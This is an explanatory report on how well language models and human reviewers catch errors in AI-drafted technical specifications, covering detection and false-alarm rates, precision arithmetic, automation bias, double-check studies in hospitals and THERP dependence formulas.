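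Five models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) each detected at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. This is far better than the older models did on papers and financial reports, but the task was easier. Each request contained a single calculation, all the inputs were correct, and 85% of the errors changed the result by at least 5%. A crude program that did no calculation and only flagged unusual results caught 37% of the errors.

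The cheaper and open models raised many more false alarms. Mistral Large 3 flagged 67% of the correct worksheets and 85% of the correct results, while GPT-6 Luna flagged only 3% and 12%. But whenever GPT-6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected a correct result, the value it proposed instead was wrong. An organization should therefore never let a checking model's corrections go straight into a specification.

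Models seem to find a smaller share of the natural errors in AI-written text than of planted errors. In the cardiology answers discussed earlier, the checking model caught only about 39% of the wrong claims. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best checkers in Nusrat's test, accepted more than a third of the unsupported numbers in the AI-written research papers. A real result with the wrong label is harder to notice than a calculation that is off by 20%.

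### How many alerts are real

Most of a checker's alerts can be false even when its false alarm rate is low, because correct items far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a specification has 5,000 items, of which 10 are wrong, and a checker detects 90% of the errors and flags 3.4% of the correct items, similar to Oksanen's trained checker. It would flag 9 errors and about 170 correct items.

- Real errors found: 10 × 0.90 = 9
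- False alarms: 4,990 × 0.034 = about 170
- Precision: 9 ÷ (9 + 170) = 5%

So only one alert in 20 is real, the same proportion as in the Finnish check. In general, if p is the share of items that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct items that get an alert, then

precision = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table shows how the result changes for 5,000 items if the detection rate stays at 90%.

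| Wrong items | Correct items with an alert | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4% | 9 | 170 | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 90 | 167 | 35% |

The same checker has a precision of 35% on a poor draft and 5% on a good one. Precision in tests with many planted errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on real documents, where errors are usually much rarer.

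The check is still useful at 5% precision. If an engineer needs five minutes to settle each of the 179 alerts, the work takes about 15 hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole register. The engineer finds nine of the ten errors this way, but the tenth is somewhere among the 4,821 items without an alert.

Nusrat made a similar estimate, assuming that 1% of calculations are wrong. At most 9% of the seven weaker models' alerts on final results would be real, compared with 20% to 100% for the five strongest. The estimates for the strongest models vary so much because each model was tested on only 75 or 150 correct final results. A model that raises no false alarms on 150 correct results could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which would mean about 100 false alarms in a specification of 5,000 items. Relying on a very low rate requires measuring it on thousands of correct items.

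### Reducing the false alarms

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to use a better checker, since the false alarm rate differs so much between models. Showing the checker the worksheet as well as the result can also help. In Nusrat's test, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 39% of the correct calculations when it saw only the result, but 5% when it saw the worksheet. However, it also detected fewer of the errors with the worksheet, 82% instead of 96%.

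Many false alarms share a cause. In the Finnish manuals, two features of the language produced all 19 false alarms. A reviewer who sorts alerts by cause can deal with such a group quickly and add the harmless wording to the checker's examples of correct text. Suppressing every alert in the group would be risky, because a real change from "shall" to "should" might trigger an alert that looks just like the false ones.

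A program can settle some alerts before anyone reads them, for example by redoing a sum that a model has flagged as wrong. This is most useful for mathematics, which accounted for half of all false alarms in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. About 30% of the mathematical alerts on unaltered astrophysics papers were false, and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of the general alerts. A model may not use the tools it is given. With the long instructions, Claude Code wrote 21 substantial Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors. With the one-sentence request, it wrote none and found 42%.

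A model can also recheck each alert with the source open. Suppose this second pass keeps 8 of the 9 real errors and rejects 90% of the 170 false alarms. The engineer then has 25 alerts to check instead of 179, and precision rises from 5% to 32%, but one more real error is missed. Where a wrong value could kill someone, it is better to use the second pass only to decide which alerts to read first.

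*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looked for contradictions in the written rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. After five attempts at verification, it reported 13 possible contradictions among 405 rules, a list short enough to review easily. Five were real, a precision of 38.5%, and each of these cost about $11 to find. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many contradictions the rules contained.

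Each alert should include the quoted text, the source passage and a reason, so that an engineer can settle it without searching for the passages. The engineer still has to check the quotes against the texts themselves. When Oksanen's checker correctly flagged a unit error, it quoted the right values in only 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the training run.

### Errors that the author and the checker share

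If a language model wrote the draft, the same model may overlook its errors. One example from Nusrat's test is a missing distance correction in a radiotherapy calculation. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the calculation needs this correction if the machine's output was measured at a different distance from the one used for treatment. In the cases tested, leaving it out gives the patient 3% to 6.5% too much radiation.

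Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out of all 20 of its own calculations. As a checker, it accepted 17 of 20 worksheets with the same mistake. When it saw only the final results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. If it had checked its own calculations, it would have approved almost every error.

Models that used the right method in their own calculations sometimes still missed the error when checking. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 faulty worksheets. Every step shown in the worksheets was arithmetically correct, and the missing step was easy to overlook. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes in its own calculations and caught all the faulty worksheets, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught every faulty worksheet and wrong result. Nusrat chose this error after seeing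 the main results, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Using a different model as the checker helps, but only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models, so the errors missed by two strong checkers may overlap more than those missed by two weaker ones. This evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions.

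*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of findings they share divided by the number of distinct findings across both. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and reviews by different models by 37% to 46%. A second model therefore adds somewhat more new findings than a second run of the first. But overlap in what the reviewers found doesn't show how many errors they both missed.

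Measuring whether two checkers catch the same errors requires planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which errors in the astrophysics papers each system caught, using a correlation that is 1 if two systems catch exactly the same errors and 0 if their catches are unrelated. The correlations between systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. A single request and Claude Code, both with the long instructions, had a correlation of 0.48. Skepthical and Claude Code had a correlation of 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for numerical errors, although they used the same instructions and had one model in common. Skepthical uses models from three developers and always runs its numerical checks, while Claude Code decides what to check.

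The low correlation makes it useful to run both checkers. Skepthical missed 20% of the numerical errors and Claude Code missed 9%. If Skepthical had also missed every error that Claude Code missed, using both would still leave 9% undetected. With a correlation of 0.04, both would miss only about 2%, or one of the 45 numerical errors in the test. One error is too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests choosing a second checker that works differently from the first and comes from a different developer. For the relief valve, one model could compare the draft with the valve calculation while another works out the pressure from the original design data without seeing the draft. If the calculation contains the wrong pressure, only the second model could detect it.

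## How well human reviewers catch errors

In most experiments, a lone reviewer of technical material finds, on average, between a quarter and two thirds of the errors that researchers planted in it. Reviewers catch nearly all errors of some types and almost none of others.

### Experiments with planted errors

Of the jobs researchers have tested, checking a radiotherapy plan is probably the most similar to verifying a specification. The plan sets out a cancer patient's dose, the region to treat and the machine settings. Before treatment, a medical physicist checks these values against a prescription and a set of rules, and a mistake can be fatal. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, gave physicists mock treatment charts with the kinds of errors that are frequent or severe in real incident reports. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in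 *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested experienced physicists and residents, who are still in training, on automatically generated plans.

Other experiments used quite different material. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, students inspected a spreadsheet. In Godlee's *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998) and Schroter, Black and colleagues' *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), journal reviewers received medical papers with added flaws. For *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues hid errors in the drug cabinet, the wristband and the patient's record, and asked pairs of hospital staff to give morphine to a mannequin.

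| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found | Similarity to checking a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopan and colleagues | 8 physicists | 17 in 6 charts | 67% | High: values against a prescription |
| Nealon and colleagues | 8 physicists | 5 in 10 plans | 68% | High |
| Nealon and colleagues | 8 residents | 5 in 10 plans | 53% | High |
| Panko | 60 students | 8 in 1 spreadsheet | 63% | Medium: formulas and derived values |
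| Hannou and colleagues | 86 pairs of staff | 4 in 1 task | 58% | Medium: labels against a record, during practical work |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers in all | 9 major ones in each of 3 papers | 29% to 33% | Low: faults in research methods |
| Godlee | 221 journal reviewers | 8 in 1 paper | 25% | Low |

The spreadsheet result is typical of its field. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports that reviewers found an average of 60% of the errors in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Programmers who inspect code on their own find only 20% to 40%.

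The journal reviewers did worst. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review* that nobody in Godlee's experiment found more than five of the eight errors, and 16% found none. But a journal reviewer has to judge whether a paper deserves publication, which doesn't require a complete list of its faults. One participant later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. The experiment would have credited him with at most three errors, however many he had noticed.

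Stopping early explains only some of the missed errors. In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, so they hadn't simply stopped after finding enough reasons to reject. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* also cites a study of real faults in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials. Anyone who commissions a review of a specification should ask for every error, because a reviewer who only has to approve or reject the document can reasonably stop early.

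### Which errors people miss

Gopan and colleagues report these detection rates for the errors that physicists found most and least often. The isocentre is the point in the body where the radiation beams cross.

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the reference image | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% |
| Invalid quality assurance | 85% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% |
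| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | 0% |

Comparing the planned dose with the prescribed one takes a moment, and every physicist expects to do it. Using the wrong scan is harder to catch because the rest of the plan may be consistent with it. Few physicists reviewed that error, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 39%, so the true detection rate may not be zero. Still, values taken from the wrong edition of a standard would be similarly hard to catch, because the rest of the specification may be consistent with them.

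Engineers often rely on their sense of whether a result is reasonable. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, used a computer model to estimate how much this helps. The model repeatedly simulated the design of a concrete beam, with errors at rates taken mostly from surveys of students and engineers. When a result counted as unreasonable, for example a beam depth more than 50% away from the correct one, the model repeated the earlier steps. The table converts Stewart's results to errors per 1,000 designs.

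| Step | Errors before the check | Errors after it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a value from a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing the right size from a table | 12 | 12 | Almost none |

An engineer will probably notice a calculation error that puts the decimal point in the wrong place. But someone who misreads a table usually takes the value from a neighbouring row or column, and that value looks just as reasonable as the right one. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on Stewart's assumptions about what counts as unreasonable. The pattern still matters for AI drafts, because a value taken from another design can also look reasonable but be wrong for this one.

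In real checking, the size of an error also affects whether it is found, though apparently not in a simple way. *Human error in structural reliability IV* describes a survey in which practising engineers checked wind-load calculations with planted errors. It compared how often errors were detected with their size, their effect on the design and the time spent checking, and found the existing mathematical models of checking too simplistic. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, separately modelled self-checking, detailed checking by someone else, and a quick overview. Their self-checking data came from students' examination answers, so may not apply to an experienced engineer working on a familiar design.

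STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) reports interviews with structural engineers about how they noticed unreasonable results. In 23 of the 87 examples they gave, the engineer compared two approaches or situations, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. The interviews cover only errors that someone noticed, so they can't show how many errors such comparisons miss.

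Panko concludes in a review that people detect omissions at very low rates, especially when the author misunderstood the situation. In one experiment described there, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10% of them found three of the errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones, and nobody found all 14.

Reviewers' jobs also affect which errors they find. In the morphine exercise, 75% of the pairs of physicians noticed the patient's documented allergy, compared with 47% of the pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants. The pairs of nurses and assistants noticed the expired bottle more often, 69% against 46%. A pressure vessel standard probably needs a vessel designer to check the stresses and an operator to check the procedures.

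Experience within a job has a less consistent effect. In the study by Nealon and colleagues, the residents found fewer errors than the physicists. Without a checklist, half of the physicists but none of the residents noticed when the radiation failed to cover the target as prescribed. However, Panko cites an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones without finding more errors.

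### Why rare errors are harder to find

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

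Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, the effect persisted with harder targets even when people could correct themselves.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding 50 X-ray cases with cancer to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

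A specification with 10 errors in 5,000 items has one error per 500 items, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each item would work for more than eight hours, on average, between errors. In the experiment by Nealon and colleagues, half of the plans contained an error. Reviewers of a good draft may therefore detect a smaller share of its errors than the 67% or 68% that physicists achieved in these tests. How much smaller is uncertain, because searching an image differs from comparing two numbers. A register should prevent reviewers from stopping their search early, since they have to fill in every row, but it does less to counter their growing expectation that the next row will be right.

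Attention also declines during a session. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Something similar may happen in document review. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study of physicians who reviewed treatment plans together and missed 45% of the simulated errors. Detection seemed to depend on how long they spent on a plan and when in the session they reviewed it.

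Reviewers can notice an error and still approve the document. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one of five radiation therapists named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans. A review form should block approval while an alert is unresolved.

Practice with planted errors may help reviewers overcome the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2024) recommends such practice in a report on training, because a physicist may check several real treatment plans before finding a significant problem. Reviewers of specifications could practise on old drafts with planted errors before starting on a new one.

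### When the draft comes from an AI

Carelessness in a human draft often leaves visible signs. An engineer who copied a table in a hurry may also have left a sentence unfinished, which shows the reviewer where to look harder. A language model writes a clause with a wrong value as smoothly as the clauses around it. The tool in the Idaho case study still left traces, such as stray prompt instructions, but newer tools should leave fewer, so reviewers will get less warning. This argument is plausible but is not based on measurements.

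*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a presentation at the PSAM 18 conference, applies research on automation bias to nuclear regulators. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence. Stein worries that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgment can gradually change how they review without noticing.

Reviewers who rely on an AI can make two kinds of mistake. They may overlook a problem because the AI raised no alert, although the AI may be unable to detect that problem. Or they may accept a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, someone who has just read in a draft that the relief valve opens at 14 bar may see 12 bar in the valve calculation and assume it refers to some other condition. The first number a person sees influences how they interpret later ones, which psychologists call anchoring.

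Habituation makes both mistakes more likely. Stein argues that if an AI tool is right 95% of the time, its users learn that checking is usually unnecessary, and that the most serious failures come after they have learned this. Nuclear review has some protection because it takes months or years, several people examine the same submission, and they write down their reasoning. But months of reliable output also give reviewers more time to get used to trusting it, and when several people share the responsibility, each may rely on the others.

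Stein's evidence comes mainly from medicine, where biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about three times as much as accurate advice improved it. When the biased AI also explained its advice, their accuracy was still well below normal. A specification that gives a persuasive reason for a wrong value could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

An older experiment shows that people can also trust a checking tool too much. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes students who wrote with or without a grammar checker. Those with the checker made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. An engineer reviewing a language model's alerts faces the same risk with each proposed correction. The engineer may also get used to dismissing alerts if only one in 20 is real.

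Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether experts notice a wrong value in an automated system's work. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate cancer treatment plans. For five of them, the researchers had entered a wrong value at the start, and the software had built a complete plan around it. Some of these plans had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60, and others had a 3 mm safety margin around the treatment target instead of the standard 4 to 6 mm. The physicists had the standard values for dose and margin.

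The five physicists did fairly well on the dose and raised no false alarms. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80%, but their counts suggest about 70%: four of the five physicists in the first half of the test and three in the second.

The physicists did much worse on the margins. Two never commented on them, so they missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A margin surrounds a three-dimensional shape and is hard to measure by hand. Some reviewers tried to recreate it in other software, which drew it slightly differently and made correct margins look wrong. In half of the plans, the name of the target area included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but this made no difference.

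The physicists' years of experience didn't affect whether they caught the wrong margins. When the researchers raised the issue and repeated part of the test, one of the two who had ignored the margins began to flag them. That physicist could evidently have checked the margins all along but hadn't thought to.

The test was small, and all five physicists worked at the same institution. It had no comparison group with plans made by people, so it can't show that automation made anyone less careful. Nealon and colleagues found a 68% detection rate for automatically generated plans, almost the same as the 67% Gopan and colleagues found for their mock charts. The comparison is rough because the errors differed, but it gives no sign that reviewers do worse because software made the plan. Neither experiment followed reviewers through months of good output, which is when Stein expects problems to start.

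### Reading methods that help

A checklist of known errors has the most direct evidence of improving detection. When Nealon and colleagues had their eight physicists review a second set of plans with a checklist, detection rose from 68% to 88% overall, and from 25% to 75% for doses scaled too high or too low. But everyone used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. In the test with residents, the researchers assigned the checklist at random. Residents with the checklist found 70% of the errors, and those without it found 53%. That difference could be due to chance, and some residents in the checklist group had dropped out.

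The physicists' checklist had 90 items, and 80% of them found it too long. The residents' version had 18 items, mainly covering the ways automated planning goes wrong. A checklist for AI-drafted specifications could likewise focus on lost conditions, values from other designs and weakened obligations. However, Fosshage, of Sandia National Laboratories, tested a job aid for quality observers who used a simple checklist during an assembly task and found only a limited effect.

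Reading more slowly also seems to help, at least with software. Panko's paper on spreadsheet testing cites inspections in which reviewers found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% at 750 lines an hour. In another set, the rate fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200. These percentages are errors found per line, not the share of all errors present, so the rates may have fallen because reviewers went faster through cleaner code.

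Software inspectors usually limit a session to two hours. If a reviewer checks one item a minute and each page has ten items, a session would cover 120 items, or about 12 pages, and a register of 5,000 items would take 42 sessions. The pace and the number of items per page are assumptions, and an organization would do better to measure how its own reviewers' detection rate changes with speed.

The case for the remaining methods rests on reasoning. One method is to look for a single type of error on each pass, such as reading the whole draft only for conditions and then again only for obligation words. The physicist started to find wrong margins after hearing about them, which suggests that people find more errors when they know what to look for. In a study by He and colleagues, language models also found more errors when asked about one type at a time, but they raised more false alarms, and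 people might too. Extra passes also take time, so they are best kept for errors that a program can't find.

Reviewers can also write down the value they find instead of ticking "yes". Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, points out that most things in a workplace are correct, so people filling in a yes/no checklist come to expect "yes" and may give that answer without looking properly. Nakata suggests asking questions whose answers can't be guessed, such as how bright a light is instead of whether it is on. For a specification, "What is the test pressure of the small vessel?" is better than "Is the test pressure correct?" Nakata gives no measurements of how much this helps and warns that it takes longer.

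It also makes sense to work from the source towards the draft. The reviewer sees a register row with the quantity and condition but not the draft's value, finds the value in the source and enters it. A program then compares the two values. This prevents anchoring on the draft and follows Stein's advice that reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. If the reviewer misreads the source, the program will usually report a mismatch, which is a false alarm rather than a missed error. An error can still be missed if the reviewer and the language model make the same mistake, for example by both taking 30 bar from the large vessel's column. Working in this direction also exposes omissions.

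In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous, so requiring signatures may not improve error detection. Signatures are still useful as a record of who approved what.

Telling people to be more careful is also a weak remedy. *Case study 16* from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) describes a typing error that could have led to a fatal overdose if a quality check had not caught it. ASTRO recommends software limits that reject unreasonable values, and templates that remove the need to type them. After their experiment, Court and colleagues reached a similar view. They expect default margins to work best, followed by alerts when someone changes a margin, and then warnings in the user guide.

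## Making a second check independent

A second reviewer is usually less likely to catch an error that the first one missed than to catch other errors, because the two reviewers use the same documents, find the same things difficult or influence each other. If each reviewer misses a third of the errors in a specification, one error in nine would get past both if their misses were independent, but the actual share is usually higher.

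### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip this rule. Common reasons for skipping it were interruptions, a heavy workload, a belief that the risk was low, and having no second nurse available. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a record of a completed double check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently.

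One of the reviewed studies measured this directly. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy listed the steps of an independent check and required nurses not to share details of the drug beforehand. The observers called a check "primed" if one nurse gave the checking nurse any detail that the checking nurse was supposed to check.

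| What happened when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are high because they include every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work.

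For other drugs a double check was optional, and nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses. Those doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because she has doubts gets a more careful one, but the nurses chose which doses to check, so something else may explain the difference. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

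*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

### When the checks really are separate

Experiments with planted errors are more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks increased detection in a simulation. Of the pairs of nurses told to double-check, 7 of 21 identified the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to check singly. Most pairs in both groups missed them. In some cases the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured her.

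The best test of properly independent checks is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs through 41 simulations, and each pair did both single checks and independent double checks.

| Nurses | Errors found by a single check | Errors found by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
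| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years of experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The lower figure for the less experienced nurses could be due to chance. But these nurses also found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means people make less effort when they share a task. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medications.

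Nurses recognize some of these problems. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. It found that 86% believed a second person's check can catch an individual's errors, but 45% said two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check. While 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, 30% said some of their colleagues did.

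A double check can also fail because the nurses hardly check anything. In the morphine exercise by Hannou and colleagues, the pairs performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped reached the simulated patient, but in 14 of these cases the nurses did check the step that contained the error and accepted it.

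### A formula for dependence

Nuclear safety analysts have a standard way to estimate how much a second check adds, which comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They warn against "naively" assuming that human errors are independent.

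In one example, an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and either open valve is enough for the system to work. The chance of forgetting each valve is 0.01. If the two errors were independent, the chance of forgetting both would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the valves are next to each other, and the example assumes that an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, so the chance of forgetting both is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

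Most cases lie between these extremes, so THERP has five levels of dependence. Analysts choose a level based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formula for each level. In the table, k is the chance that the second checker misses an error when working independently. The last two columns assume that both checkers have the same k.

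| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses an error the first one missed | The same chance if k = 0.1 | Both miss, k = 0.1 | Both miss, k = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

High dependence works as if the second checker repeated the first one's miss half the time and checked normally the other half. If each checker alone would miss an error with probability k = 0.1, the chance that the second misses an error the first missed is (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. Of 100 errors, between five and six would get past both checkers on average, compared with one if the checkers were independent.

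A miss probability of 0.1 is optimistic for a technical document. Physicists checking treatment plans missed about a third of the planted errors, so the last column uses k = 1/3. At that rate, 11 of 100 errors would get past two independent checkers, and 22 would get past two highly dependent ones.

In the nursing trial, a single check missed 33.7% of the errors and double checks missed 22%. Two independent checks would miss about 11% (0.337 × 0.337). The formula for high dependence predicts about 23% (0.337 × (1 + 0.337) ÷ 2), which is surprisingly close to the trial's result. Reduced effort by each nurse could produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove that the nurses influenced each other. Still, asking two people to check separately was evidently not enough to make their misses independent.

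Two people who check a draft separately can still miss the same errors. Suppose the draft has 100 errors, 90 obvious ones that every engineer finds and 10 well-hidden ones that no engineer finds. Each checker misses 10% of the errors, and a second checker finds nothing new. No physicist noticed that the treatment plan was based on the wrong scan, and that error may also have been well hidden.

### How reliable the formula is

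The formulas look more precise than they are. According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), THERP's data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, none of which is much like checking a specification, and from expert estimates.

The weights for dependence have even less support. Low, moderate and high dependence have weights of 5%, 14% and 50%, and Yang and Park report that these had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

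Yang and Park have now tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They found weights from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two cases in which both actions failed. Pairs with no such cases would have given a weight of zero, but none are among these eight, so the estimates probably make dependence look stronger than it usually is. The estimates also concern consecutive actions by an operator, not two people checking the same value.

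Newer methods analyze more closely why errors are linked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a model of how one failure changes the circumstances of later actions. The research institute EPRI released its own method in 2025 (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*).

For a specification, the THERP formulas are best used to show a range. If a plan is acceptable only when its two checks are fully independent, it probably needs a better second check.

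### Ways to make the second check different

Kelly and Boring distinguish direct from indirect dependence. Dependence is direct if the result of one task affects the next, for example when a reviewer sees that a colleague has marked a value as verified and so looks less carefully. It is indirect if an outside condition links the two, such as a tight deadline that leads both reviewers to defer to the author. Hiding the first result prevents direct dependence. But the reviewers may still use the same faulty source or unsuitable method, so it also helps to use a different source or method for the second check.

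| Method | Cost | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate from the source without seeing the draft | An engineer's time for each value | A wrong source, or a misreading that both people make |
| Use a different method | Often the most work per value, and it may need a test or special software | A wrong input used by both methods |
| Ask someone from a different discipline | A second specialist's time | Details that each specialist leaves to the other |
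| Write two separate drafts and compare them | A second draft, a second register and time to settle the differences | The same misreading in both, or a requirement missing from the sources |
| Use a person and a program | Setting up the program and dealing with its alerts | A wrong source, or a condition that the program can't read and the person overlooks |

These comparisons rest mainly on reasoning, as there are few measurements outside data entry.

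In a blind recalculation, the engineer works from the design data without seeing the draft, which prevents anchoring. This is slow, so it makes sense to reserve it for the values that protect people. If 100 of a specification's 5,000 items are safety limits and each takes half an hour, recalculating them takes 50 hours.

Redoing a calculation the same way can repeat a mistake, as happened with the fuel on Flight 143, but a different method may expose it. For example, an engineer could compare a calculated wall thickness with the results of a pressure test on a similar vessel. A rough method can catch a large error, though it may not distinguish 9 bar from 9.3 bar.

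Someone from another discipline will ask different questions. A vessel designer may confirm that the valve opens at the right pressure, while an operator notices that it would discharge hot steam onto a walkway. But each may assume that the other has checked the tolerance, so the register should name one person responsible for each item.

Comparing two separate drafts works like double data entry. Nakata cites a report that 10% to 15% of typing errors get through this check, because some mistakes are easy for anyone to make. Nakata also notes that duplication doubles the cost and considers it justified only for limited amounts of exceptionally important data.

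Suppose two drafts each have 10 wrong values among 5,000. If the errors fall at random, a value that is wrong in one draft has only a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong in the other, and comparing the drafts would miss it only if both had the same wrong value. The comparison would therefore expose almost every error. If drafts shared errors as often as typists do, about one of the ten would match and go unnoticed.

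Language models greatly reduce the work of producing a second draft, but two models tend to miss some of the same things. They may also receive the same damaged input. If a conversion program drops the column headings from a table, both models could take the test pressure from the large vessel's column. It is therefore worth using a different conversion for the second draft, or having a person copy the most important tables. When a program compares the two registers, a requirement missing from only one draft will appear as an unmatched row.

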